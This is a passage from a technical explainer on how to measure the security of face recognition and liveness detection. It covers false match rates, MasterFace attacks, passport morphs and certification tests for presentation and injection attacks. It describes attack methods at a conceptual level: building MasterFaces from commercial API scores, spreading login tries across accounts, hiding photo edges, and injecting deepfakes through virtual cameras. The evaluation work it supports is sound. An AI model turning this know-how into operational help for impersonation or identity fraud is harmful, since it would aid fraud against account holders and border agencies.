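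*Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports another vendor's raw counts, which were 146 false matches in about 7.9 million comparisons and 50 in about 250,000 comparisons of similar people. The rates are about 0.002% and 0.02%, so this system's multiple was close to the median. Fayyaz describes the second result as within the rally's goal, but it is twice the 0.01% goal that Paravision gives. If the similar pairs are a subset of the 7.9 million, about 3% of the pairs produced a third of the false matches. In that case, no system tested on these volunteers could have had a multiple much above 32, even if all its false matches were between similar people. The 250,000 comparisons involve at most 1,632 people, so the 0.02% is only a rough estimate.

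DHS had found similar results in an earlier test of systems at a target FMR of 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that only two of 14 systems were in the expected range when the impostors were matched, and ten were too permissive. Researcher Yevgeniy Sirotin gave a rule of thumb that matching raises the FMR about tenfold, so an owner without demographic data might set a target ten times stricter. This seems sensible, although a stricter target rejects more genuine customers, and how many more depends on the algorithm's error trade-off curve.

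A stricter target lowers the average false match rate, but some victims may remain easier to impersonate than others. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested one system on simulated video of 4,991 synthetic people, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%. Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had 2 to 2.5 times the average rate. The gap could differ on real selfies. Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that DHS has since described a second rally with tougher datasets and plans to name the systems in the third.

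Matched FMR also understates a determined thief, because it still draws the impostor at random from within the group. Suppose the thief has $K$ stolen cards from people of their own sex, age group and ethnicity, and can tell which one the bank's matcher would score highest. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the best card works is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR}_{\text{matched}})^K$$

If the false match rate (FMR) for matched impostors is 0.02%, a thief using one random card succeeds 1 time in 5,000, but a thief who can pick the best match from 1,000 cards succeeds about 18% of the time. In practice, the thief has to choose the card by eye or with other software, so the real figure is probably lower. An identical twin doesn't need to search, and Grother puts identical twins at 0.7% of the US population.

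### The sample that matches the most people

Instead of choosing a victim, an attacker can choose a face that resembles as many people as possible and try it on anybody. For a sample $x$, let $p(x,T)$ be the chance that it scores at or above the threshold $T$ against a randomly chosen enrolled person. FMR is the average of $p(x,T)$ over the samples of ordinary people. The wolf attack probability is its maximum over every sample the system would accept as input:

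$$\text{WAP}(T) = \max_x \, p(x,T)$$

The false match rate (FMR) for randomly chosen impostors can be far lower than the success rate of an attacker who chooses which sample to present. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 samples match nobody, and the remaining one matches 1% of the population. The FMR is 1 in a million, but an attacker who finds that one sample gets into 1 in 100 accounts.

FMR is easy to estimate. The wolf attack probability is harder, because nobody can try every possible input, so a search for the best sample gives only a lower bound. A failed search may just mean that the search was poor. The tester also has to measure success on people who played no part in the search, or the result will partly reflect how well the sample fits the people used to find it.

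*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that "MasterFaces", synthetic faces that each match many people, can work on modern face recognition systems. Researchers had earlier made such faces with image generators, but follow-up studies found that these worked only on outdated systems and did no better than random faces on modern ones. The new method searches for a small set of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a system compares, so that as many people as possible fall close to at least one of them. It then reconstructs a face from each embedding. To fit the set to a commercial service, the attacker buys access to the same service and studies the scores it gives to pairs of the attacker's own pictures. This cost about $100 for Amazon's Rekognition.

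The attacker in this study knows nothing about the victim and gets 5, 10 or 30 tries. Random faces provide the baseline. With $Q$ tries, their chance of success is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^Q \approx Q \times \text{FMR}$$

At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the calculated success rate for random faces is 0.05% for 5 tries and 0.3% for 30. At 1 in 100,000, it is 0.005% and 0.03%. The table shows the results on 10,572 people from a public face dataset, for the openly available model ElasticFace and for Amazon's service. The multiples in brackets compare MasterFaces with the measured success rate of random faces. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, that measured rate was up to about twice the calculated one.

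| FMR | Tries | Random faces, calculated | MasterFaces, ElasticFace | MasterFaces, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.445% (8.1×) | 0.158% (2.9×) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.788% (7.1×) | 0.328% (3.0×) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 2.197% (6.6×) | 1.039% (3.1×) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.040% (4.0×) | 0.014% (1.8×) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 0.112% (5.3×) | 0.051% (3.4×) |
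| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.03% | 0.285% (4.6×) | 0.153% (3.4×) |

When a second dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, is included, the multiples range from 2.03 to 8.17 at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and from 1.75 to 9.5 at 1 in 100,000. The extremes at the stricter setting are uncertain. The 9.5 compares 0.076% with 0.008% on a dataset of about 13,000 images, so it is based on ten faces at most, and Amazon's 0.014% in the table amounts to one or two people. The 2.197% for ElasticFace is much more reliable because it covers more than 200 people.

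These are still small probabilities for a single account. They grow quickly in a search, where a face can match any one of the people enrolled. At an office door that recognises 100 employees, with 30 tries and an FMR of 1 in 10,000 per comparison, the chance of getting in would be about 65% based on the Amazon figure, compared with about 28% for random faces.

The MasterFaces for Amazon's service looked like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnicities. A test restricted to demographically matched pairs would miss those false matches, so an owner who measures the FMR on such pairs still has to test for this attack separately.

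Paik and colleagues suggest adding noise to the scores that commercial services return, and urge more caution about disclosing which service a product uses. Both would probably help, but only partly. When the researchers built the faces on a different model, without using Amazon's scores, attacks of 30 tries still succeeded against Amazon's service 0.568% of the time at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. This is about half the tailored attack's rate but well above the 0.33% measured for random faces. All these tests used digital image files, so the percentages apply to the matcher, not the whole product.

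### One photograph, two people

Two people can also choose each other as accomplices and create a false match in advance by blending their portraits into one image, called a morph, and submitting it with a passport application. If the agency accepts the morph, it issues a genuine passport that both can travel on. Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide for agencies, that morphs work best when the two people share sex, age and race, because a border officer is then unlikely to notice anything wrong.

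A morph succeeds only if everyone who contributed to it can use it. Researchers therefore count joint successes, in what they call the mated morph presentation match rate:

$$\text{MMPMR}(T) = \frac{\text{morphs that score at or above } T \text{ with every contributor}}{\text{all morphs tested}}$$

The contributors' scores come from new photographs, not the ones used to make the morph. Counting matches separately for each contributor would give the wrong answer, because if 90% of morphs match the first and 90% match the second, anywhere from 80% to 90% may match both. The share that match both also depends on the morphing software and on which people the tester paired, so a test with many poorly matched pairs will make a system look safer than it is. An ISO/IEC standard for such tests was in its final draft when Ngan and Grother wrote.

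Raising the matcher's threshold high enough to stop most morphs would also stop many travellers whose passports are about to expire. A morph tends to score lower than a recent genuine photograph of the same person but higher than a photograph of a stranger, and so does a genuine photograph that is ten years old.

Agencies can instead run a morph detector. Some detectors examine only the submitted photograph for traces of blending. Ngan and Grother report that these detectors work well on morphs from software they were trained on, but often very poorly on other morphs, and that printing and scanning can remove some of the traces. Other detectors compare the photograph with a trusted live picture, and their accuracy is more consistent across morphing methods. They suit a border gate, where the traveller is present, better than a postal application.

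Where an agency judges morphs to be rare, Ngan and Grother suggest setting the detection threshold high enough that reviewers can handle the daily number of false alarms. An agency with 10,000 applications a day and staff to investigate 50 could tolerate a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. If one application a day contains a morph and the detector catches 70% of morphs at that threshold, about one alert in 70 is real. Police watchlists have the same base-rate problem. Because nearly all the alerts are false, reviewers may well start to dismiss the real ones too.

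The agency in this example also knew how common morphs were, which real agencies don't. Ngan and Grother write that the prevalence is unknown and hard to measure without detectors, and that traditional border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases. An agency that has found few morphs could therefore set a high threshold, which would cause it to miss more of them and keep its count low. Periodically checking a random sample of applications at a much lower threshold would help reveal the morphs it misses. For remote enrolment, where the risk is greater, the guide suggests using a low threshold and sending suspicious applicants to enrol in person.

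A morph detector at a border gate adds its own false rejections to the matcher's. In the guide, Ngan and Grother mention making the matcher slightly less strict to compensate, but it would then accept more impostors, including travellers who carry a lookalike's passport. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many such travellers there are compared with people carrying morphs, and an airport is unlikely to know either number.

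### Whether retry limits help

Locking an account after a few failed attempts does help against MasterFaces. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, cutting the number of tries allowed from 30 to 5 lowered the success rate on Amazon's service from about 1% to 0.16%. But Paik and colleagues point out that such limits can reset after a while or after a successful login. An attacker who gets five new tries each day has had 30 by the sixth day.

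An attacker who doesn't care which account they open can also spread tries across many accounts without exceeding the limit on any of them. With five tries on each of 1,000 accounts, the 0.158% rate gives about a 79% chance of opening at least one, compared with about 42% for random faces. To detect this, the system's owner has to count failures across accounts, for instance by device or network address, but an attacker can vary those too.

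The limit on selfies hardly matters for the thief with the stolen cards. If the thief's face scores above the threshold against the portrait on the chosen card, the first selfie will usually succeed. If it doesn't, four more selfies of the same face add much less than four independent attempts would. The thief made the useful attempts earlier, while choosing a card, where the bank couldn't see them.

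Two people sharing a passport with a morphed photograph don't need retries either, since both can expect to match at the first attempt. The agency has to stop morphs before it issues the passport. Ngan and Grother consider this one of the most effective defences, and they prefer that a trusted attendant take the photograph in person and send it straight to the agency.

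## Resistance to fakes shown to the sensor

A thief who doesn't look like anyone on the stolen cards can instead hold a cardholder's photograph up to the phone, and the bank then depends on its presentation attack detector to catch the fake. Passive detectors examine only the camera image. Active detectors also ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices add hardware such as infrared lights or depth sensors.

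Testers measure a detector by presenting fakes and counting the ones it misses. For an accuracy test, they can recruit volunteers who resemble the system's users. They cannot collect representative fakes in the same way, because attackers decide which fakes to make and will keep using whichever ones work.

### Attack types and error rates

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) groups fakes by production method. Fake fingerprints that share a material and a recipe form one attack type, even if they copy many people's ridge patterns, and a change of material creates another type. (The standard's own name for this is a species of presentation attack instrument. It uses "attack type" more broadly, to include things like the attacker's aim and whether anyone supervises the sensor.)

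The standard also defines attack potential as an attacker's capability, given their knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. DHS uses three classes of attack in its tests. As the vendor Facephi describes them, Class A covers paper prints and pictures on a screen, Class B covers paper masks and videos on a screen, and Class C covers sophisticated fakes that need specialised hardware and a significant investment.

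For attack type $i$, the three main error rates are

$$\text{APCER}_i = \frac{\text{attacks of type } i \text{ that the detector classifies as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of type } i}$$

$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks}}{\text{all genuine presentations}}$$

$$\text{IAPAR}_i = \frac{\text{impersonation attacks of type } i \text{ that the whole system accepts}}{\text{all impersonation attacks of type } i}$$

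If $M_i$ is the share of attacks past the detector that the matcher also accepts, then

$$\text{IAPAR}_i = \text{APCER}_i \times M_i$$

Suppose a detector misses 20% of masks of some type, and the matcher accepts 30% of the masks that get through. The IAPAR is 6%. A tester who knows only that the matcher accepts 30% of *all* such masks can't reliably multiply the two rates, because the masks that look most alive may also look most like the victim. For a good photograph, $M_i$ is probably close to 100%, so APCER is a fair estimate of IAPAR. For a crude mask, $M_i$ could be far lower. Most published tests cover only the detector and report APCER.

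As with matching, a stricter threshold rejects more genuine users, so an APCER is hard to interpret without the BPCER at the same threshold. ISO/IEC also defines a measure that adds IAPAR to the false reject rate.

### Why the worst type comes first

ISO/IEC defines APCER for one attack type at a time. To describe a detector's resistance to attackers of a given potential, it uses the type that succeeds most often:

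$$\text{APCER}_{AP} = \max_{i \,\in\, AP} \text{APCER}_i$$

where $AP$ is the set of tested types within that attack potential.

The standard explains the choice with an example. Two systems face ten attack types, each presented 100 times. System 1 catches every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it misses 10% of attacks overall. System 2 misses 15% of the attacks of each type. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time, and would defeat System 2 only about once in seven attempts. System 1 is better only if another safeguard, such as a guard at the door, prevents the tenth type.

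Some real detectors perform like System 1. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers. At a BPCER of 1%, one algorithm, from the US company ID R&D, missed none of the printed photos and screens but missed 42% of the attacks in each of two other types.

An average would also have depended on how many images of each type NIST held. Across the five types of impersonation attack, the algorithm's average APCER, weighted by the number of images, is about 29%, mostly because one of the two types it handled badly made up more than half of the images. If the image counts for that type and for photos and screens had been swapped, the same detector's average would have been about 12%.

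### NIST's test of passive detectors

The NIST test used about 20,000 attack images of nine types and 21,000 genuine ones. NIST did not name the types in advance, and afterwards it named only those that several developers could detect well. It ran each algorithm at one setting that rejects 1% of genuine users, which might suit an airport gate, and at another that misses 1% of attacks, which might suit a bank. An image that an algorithm failed to process counted as a detected attack, so a failure on a genuine image raised the BPCER.

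The table gives the lowest APCER that any algorithm achieved on each type at the first setting. NIST tested all nine types as evasion attempts and five of them also as impersonation attempts.

| Attack type | Best APCER, impersonation | Best APCER, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, undisclosed | 7% | 13% |
| 2, undisclosed | – | 12% |
| 3, flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| 4, undisclosed | 13% | 62% |
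| 5, undisclosed | – | 0% |
| 6, protective face mask | – | 0% |
| 7, undisclosed | 1.2% | 14% |
| 8, printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| 8, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| 9, undisclosed | – | 5.2% |

These results come from different algorithms, so no buyer could have bought one product that achieved them all. The algorithm that did best on Type 1 impersonation attacks was not in the top ten on Type 4, where even the tenth-ranked algorithm missed 59% of attacks.

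The 13% and the 62% for Type 4 come from the same 619 images. Each developer could submit one function for detecting impersonation and another for detecting evasion. NIST ran both on the same attacks, since anyone trying to look like somebody else is also trying not to look like themselves. One CyberLink algorithm missed 13% of the Type 4 images with its impersonation function and 63% with its evasion function. For silicone masks, the figures were 1% and 60%. Since the fakes were identical, the difference came from what the developer had built each function to detect. A buyer who wants to stop people evading a watchlist therefore can't rely on a detector's results against impersonation.

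At a stricter setting, which missed only 1% of Type 4 impersonation attacks, the best algorithm rejected 20% of genuine users. That algorithm was not among the top ten at the first setting, so the ranking depends on the setting as well as on the attack.

NIST tested the photo and screen attacks in two versions. In the ordinary images, the edge of the paper or tablet was usually visible, along with the hands holding it. The other version was zoomed in far enough to hide both. Ngan and colleagues found that errors rose for every algorithm on the zoomed images. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics that had missed no ordinary photos or screens fell out of the top ten, which means it missed about 6% or more of the zoomed ones. On the evasion task, the error rate of one of Aware's algorithms rose from 8% to 31%. The detectors had evidently relied in part on the edges and hands, which an attacker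 can easily keep out of view. A test with only the ordinary images would have overstated how well they detect photo attacks.

Some algorithms did better when they received a video of the same event, but the evidence is weak because the impersonation test included only 79 attack videos. With video, one algorithm's APCER fell from 9% to 3%, while another's rose from 1% to 4%, a difference of two or three attacks. Combining detectors looked more promising, because when NIST added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation type. To get past the combination, an attacker would need a fake that fools several detectors with different weaknesses. NIST also compared BPCER by race and sex and saw no obvious pattern across the algorithms.

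These results are almost four years old, and detectors have probably improved since. NIST's test was also limited to stored colour images of cooperative people, so it could not include depth sensors, infrared light or requests to turn the head. It did not cover injection attacks or measure the effect of low light, which Howard and colleagues have since tested on smartphones.

### DHS tests with phones and volunteers

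More recently, DHS tested commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, whose results came out in 2024. About 660 volunteers tried six active systems on phones, while 15 passive systems processed samples DHS had already collected. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, DHS set limits of 3% for both APCER and BPCER. It also reported each system's results on its worst phone and against the worst type and class of attack.

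Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, but one system missed 88%, so a buyer who had read only that the industry was good at stopping photographs could still have bought the one that missed most of them.

The active systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, so none met the 3% limit. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over. An overall BPCER would hide this difference, and a bank with many older customers should expect a higher rate than the vendor advertises. The median passive system made no errors on genuine users, but the comparison favors passive systems because they received finished pictures and did not have to get a usable one from a volunteer.

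The successor to this test was the detection track of the Remote Identity Validation Rally, whose results came out in March 2026. It covered six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems kept errors on genuine users (BPCER) within DHS's limits, but only one, from Paravision, met the threshold for missed attacks (APCER). Incode says that it had the second-lowest APCER among the passive systems, which would still be too high to meet DHS's threshold.

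Three vendors' results show how different a good system can look:

| System | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | below 0.5% |
| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io, active | 0% | 6% |

Idemia's system was the only active one to meet every threshold. Identy.io's was the only one of the 18 systems to stop every attack, and Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that it was also the fastest active system and had the most satisfied users. However, it missed the 5% threshold for BPCER, as did three of the other active systems. The company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), attributes the 6% BPCER to iPhones and gives 3.4% for Android phones. It also describes the detector as needing no gestures. In the rally, "active" meant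 that DHS tested the whole capture process with live users, so a buyer can't infer from the label whether customers will have to turn their heads.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 genuine applications and 50 photo or mask attacks a day. At the rally's rates, Paravision's system would reject fewer than 50 genuine applicants and miss about one attack. Identy.io's would miss no attacks but reject up to 600 genuine applicants, depending on their phones. A bank that can offer rejected applicants a video call might well prefer Identy.io's system, while Paravision's is probably better for a service that opens low-value accounts. The comparison assumes that the bank's attackers use the same mix of fakes as DHS did, but they have no reason to do so once they learn which fakes work.

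The rally's results also suggest that cheaper attacks can be harder to stop than expensive ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's passive system blocked every attack in Class C, the most expensive class, but still failed to meet the overall APCER threshold, so the attacks it missed must have come from Classes A and B. If DHS had tested only its most sophisticated fakes, assuming that a detector that stops them will also stop a printed photo, this system would have had a perfect score.

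### What a certificate proves

Most buyers will see a certificate from a commercial laboratory before they see results like these. The best known laboratory for face systems is iBeta, which tests under the ISO/IEC standard. The standard sets no attack levels or pass marks. As Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* explains, iBeta set its own, including three levels of attack, and they have become a de facto standard. To pass, a product must accept no attacks, but the limit on BPCER is often 15%, so a product that turns away one genuine user in seven can earn the same certificate as one that turns away nobody. iBeta's public list includes only the products that passed, and many vendors choose not to publish their BPCER.

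Paravision has an interest in this comparison, since it did very well in the rally and recommends the rally as the better buying guide. But its own results support the point. Its detector had 0% for both error rates at iBeta's Level 2, but an APCER of 1.7% in the rally. Identy.io likewise reports 0% for both rates at Levels 1 and 2, but had a BPCER of 3.4% to 6% in the rally. The products may have changed between the tests, and the rally included Class C attacks, which go beyond Level 2. Even so, a buyer could not have predicted from either vendor's perfect laboratory score how its product would perform with DHS's volunteers and fakes.

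The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric components by their IAPAR, which includes the effect of the matcher. The change log in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records earlier limits of 15% for one level and 7% for a stricter one, so a product could have passed the stricter level even if one impersonation attack in 15 succeeded. "Certified" can therefore mean that the detector accepted no attacks under one scheme, or that the whole system accepted a few under another. Converting either result into the other requires the matcher's share, $M_i$.

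When a detector stops every attack, the strength of the evidence depends on how many attempts the laboratory made with each attack type. Suppose it made 150 attempts with each of six types and the detector stopped them all. By the rule of three, the true APCER for any one type could still be as high as 2%. Pooling the 900 attempts to claim an upper limit of 0.33% would repeat the mistake of averaging over types, because that limit applies to a random mixture of the six fakes and an attacker will use the one that works best.

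A clean result can be weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests for two other reasons. The first is that, as ISO/IEC notes, the uncertainty depends on how many separate fakes and how many people the test involved. A laboratory that makes its 150 attempts with only a handful of masks learns much more about those masks than about others made from the same recipe. The second is that failures may go unpublished. A detector that misses 1% of fakes of some type has about a 22% chance of passing a test of 150 attempts. If its vendor could submit it three times without changing it, the chance of at least one clean run would be about 53%, and the public would see only the pass.

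A failed test is much easier to interpret than a pass, because a single accepted attack proves that the fake can work, however few attempts the laboratory made. The exact acceptance rate is less informative because, as ISO/IEC warns, another tester with more skill or better materials could get a different rate with the same type of fake.

### Fakes that nobody brought to the test

All of these tests use fakes that the testers thought of. According to the ISO/IEC standard, a representative set of fakes may be impossible to find. Any material that can hold the shape of a fingerprint is a possible fake, and changes in its mixture, age, thickness, moisture or temperature can affect the detector. By the standard's estimate, testers could easily define tens of thousands of fingerprint attack types with existing materials alone. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations,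 and the results would still not apply to new materials.

Even if testers could list every type of fake an attacker might make, drew nine at random, and found that a detector stopped all nine completely, they could not rule out that more than a quarter of all types would get through. If a share $u$ of all types defeats the detector, the chance of this result is $(1-u)^9$, which equals 5% when $u$ is about 28%. An attacker needs only one type that works. Real tests give weaker evidence, because testers don't draw at random but choose fakes that people have already described, which developers have had time to prepare for.

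Fingerprint researchers have worked on this problem the longest. The LivDet competitions have compared fingerprint detectors since 2009, and later competitions covered face and iris. The most informative tests use materials the detector wasn't trained on, because a detector may learn what gelatine looks like without learning what skin looks like. Schuckers (2025), who co-wrote a review of the series, concluded from the results over the years that algorithms are improving but that attack detection "is still not a solved problem". The summary of those results averages APCER and BPCER over the top two entrants in each competition, which is useful for following the field's progress but can't show whether one unfamiliar material defeats an otherwise excellent detector.

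New fakes also keep appearing for faces. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), for example, added a dataset of nylon masks for testing whether detectors can detect a kind of fake they were not built for. A certificate issued before November 2025 is unlikely to cover these masks.

Testers have three partial answers to this objection. One is to keep the attack types secret. NIST did so to encourage detectors that work broadly and discourage tuning to particular fakes, reasoning that real attackers don't advertise their methods either. The high error rates on several undisclosed types suggest that secrecy did reveal weaknesses that a published list might have hidden. However, every type in the NIST test was already public knowledge, so even the undisclosed ones weren't new. Secrecy also makes the results less useful to buyers, because someone who learns that the best algorithm misses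 13% of "Type 4" attacks can't judge how likely such attacks are or take precautions against them.

A laboratory can also make a smaller claim by rating how much expertise and equipment the successful fakes required, rather than trying to show that a detector stops all fakes. ISO/IEC recommends that testers assume an attacker who always presents fakes of the best possible quality, and then grade the effort behind whatever succeeds. These grades are useful when a detector fails. If the only fake that works takes a specialist weeks to make, the detector may be good enough for a shop's loyalty scheme but inadequate for a border. Grading is less useful when a detector passes, because the result still depends on which types of fake were tested at each level. An untested cheap fake might still work, and the results for Aware's passive system and for NIST's zoomed photographs show that cheap attacks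 can succeed where a buyer would least expect them. Prices also fall, so a fake that needs specialised hardware today may not need it in five years.

The third is to test again. FIDO raised the number of attack types at one of its levels from six to eight, and later added deepfake videos to its attacks in August 2023. DHS plans to keep repeating its rally, and Singal reports that the second includes deepfake detection. In Europe, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that providers of qualified trust services, such as legally recognised electronic signatures, have until the end of 2026 to complete tests covering presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching.

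The results so far suggest that tests are worth repeating, because a vendor's score on one set of attacks is a poor predictor of its score on the next. ID R&D's passive algorithm missed 42% of two attack types in NIST's 2023 test. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that the company's passive system detected every attack in DHS's demonstration a year later. Idemia's active system also stopped every attack in that demonstration, but then had an APCER of 3.3% in the rally. The fakes changed between tests, and the products may have too, so these figures don't show that one company's product improved and the other's got worse.

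A retest can include a new fake only after somebody has discovered it, and attackers may discover it first. The product also changes between tests. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, so a bank whose vendor updates the detector every month will usually rely on results for a version its customers no longer have.

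## Attacks injected behind the sensor

A thief can use a deepfake, a video in which software has replaced the thief's face with a cardholder's, against the bank in two ways. In a presentation attack, the thief plays the video on a tablet in front of the phone's camera. In an injection attack, the thief bypasses the physical camera and feeds the video into the bank's web page through a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a real camera.

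In a talk reported in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs said that the best liveness detectors can easily recognise a fake on a screen, which pushes attackers to bypass the camera and inject a file instead. An injected file doesn't show the tablet edge or hand that detectors in NIST's test had evidently relied on. An attacker can also inject a genuine recording of the victim.

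ISO/IEC's standards for presentation attack detection, the 30107 series, describe nine points where a biometric system can be attacked but cover only the first, the capture device. *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), notes this limit and covers the second point, where an attacker replaces the sample between capture and feature extraction. An APCER therefore counts no injected samples, and Identy.io's perfect score in DHS's first rally doesn't show how often injection attacks would succeed.

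### What the testers inject

CEN approved its specification, CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024 for an initial three years. The French standards body AFNOR proposed an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, and national bodies voted on the proposal late that year, according to ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024). Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), builds on the European text, and its details may still change.

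In the draft, an attack type is a delivery method combined with a kind of content. Some delivery methods imitate a camera, and others replace the picture on its way from the real camera to the rest of the system. The content may be an unaltered recording, an altered one such as a deepfake, or a wholly artificial face. For delivery method $j$ and content $k$, the chance that an impersonation succeeds is

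$$P_{jk} = d_j \times c_{jk} \times m_{jk}$$

where $d_j$ is the chance that the method delivers the file without the system noticing, $c_{jk}$ the chance that the content checks then accept the file, and $m_{jk}$ the chance that the matcher accepts a file that has got that far. The corresponding formula for presentation attacks had no $d_j$, since anyone can hold a photograph up to a camera.

Device checks reduce $d_j$ by looking for virtual cameras or altered phones, or by using cryptography to confirm that a picture came from the real camera. Content checks reduce $c_{jk}$ by searching for traces of editing, or by asking the user to do something that a prepared video is unlikely to show.

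The draft has three levels of evaluation. Persona (2026), an identity verification company, gives the same minimum numbers of methods and kinds of content for the European specification.

| Level | Kinds of content | Delivery methods | Time for the whole evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none required | none required | self-assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | at least 10 | at least 2 | 25 person-days |
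| High | at least 15 | at least 3 | at least 30 person-days |

### One success is enough to fail

The draft has no equivalent of APCER. The laboratory discovers a vulnerability when an attack works once and exploits it when the attack works again. The product then fails if the attack is easy enough to count at the chosen level. Conference slides hosted by NIST describe this as a "deterministic approach".

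The draft requires error rates only for genuine users. A laboratory runs at least 300 genuine transactions and reports BPCER for an attack detector, or FNMR for a full system that includes the matcher. The rate has to agree with the developer's stated figure, and the draft recommends a maximum of 15%. The draft's FNMR formula currently duplicates the BPCER formula, apparently by mistake, so it counts users whom the system classifies as attackers and omits those whom the matcher rejects.

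The laboratory decides whether a successful attack counts by awarding points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access it required, separately for developing the attack and for repeating it. At the Substantial level, a product must withstand every attack that scores below 40. If an attack that scores 40 or more succeeds, the product can still pass, and the laboratory records the attack as a residual risk. The developer may keep the report private, so a buyer has to ask about these risks. The draft notes that an attack's rating can change over time, so a residual risk may later become an attack that the product should have withstood.

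### What a fixed time budget can establish

An attack might take experts in several fields more than 25 days to develop, but then be repeatable by anyone within an hour using an ordinary phone and public information. It would score 10 points for development time and 7 for expertise. If nothing else about it were difficult, the total would be 17, which the draft classes as Basic. The low score is sensible because the attack is so easy to repeat. A Substantial certificate is supposed to exclude such attacks, but the evaluation for it has only 25 person-days, which also have to cover the paperwork, the preparation of fakes and the final report. A laboratory that followed the draft exactly could easily miss the attack.

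Laboratories do have advantages over criminals. They may see confidential documents or test with some protections switched off, and they bring methods from earlier evaluations. But a clean result still depends on how long they looked. Suppose a team has a constant chance $\lambda$ per day of finding a working attack. The chance of finding none in $B$ days is $e^{-\lambda B}$, so the rule of three applies to days as it does to trials, with an upper bound of

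$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{B}$$

If an evaluation team searches for 40 days without finding a working attack, the upper bound on its chance of success is 0.075 a day at 95% confidence. At that confidence, such a team would need at least 13 days on average to find one, or about 8 if the search had lasted only 25 days. If the true average were 100 days, a 40-day evaluation would find nothing about two times in three, while an equally skilled criminal team working for 250 days would succeed about 92% of the time. Real searches don't have a constant daily chance of success, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a pass is much better evidence of security against casual attackers than against a patient group. Several such groups may also be searching at once, and they can sell each other what they find.

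### The laboratory results so far

The longest published search for a working injection attack is Ingenium Biometric Laboratories' evaluation of iProov. Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reports that the laboratory found no successful way to deliver an attack in 40 days. According to iProov (2026), the test allowed more time and used more complex attacks than the European specification's High level.

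BixeLab, another laboratory, tested Aware's detector with 600 injection attempts, using ten kinds of content and four delivery methods. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that none succeeded and that the BPCER was 0%. *Aware’s Intelligent Liveness Blocks 600 Injection Attacks, Achieves 0% Error Rate* says that Aware's total of 900 test scenarios includes 300 genuine transactions. If BixeLab spread the 600 attempts evenly over all 40 combinations, each had 15. That would be too few to estimate a success rate well, since an attack that works 10% of the time would fail all 15 attempts about one time in five. Fifteen failures are stronger evidence if an attack that works at all works nearly every time. This is plausible for delivery methods but less so for deepfakes, whose quality varies.

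In October 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reported another test in which no attack succeeded. Vendors also quote an APCER for these tests, although the ISO/IEC draft doesn't define one for injection. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* gives 0% for both APCER and BPCER in a 2025 evaluation of Oz Forensics' web, Android and iPhone software.

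All of these vendors passed, and each laboratory chooses its own attacks, so the results can't show which product is best. Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, reports that the number of qualified laboratories is increasing, but accreditation for this test has not kept up. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* reports that the US accreditation programme, NVLAP, does not yet accredit injection testing to the European specification. BixeLab therefore described its 2026 evaluation of Advance.AI as "in close alignment" with that specification.

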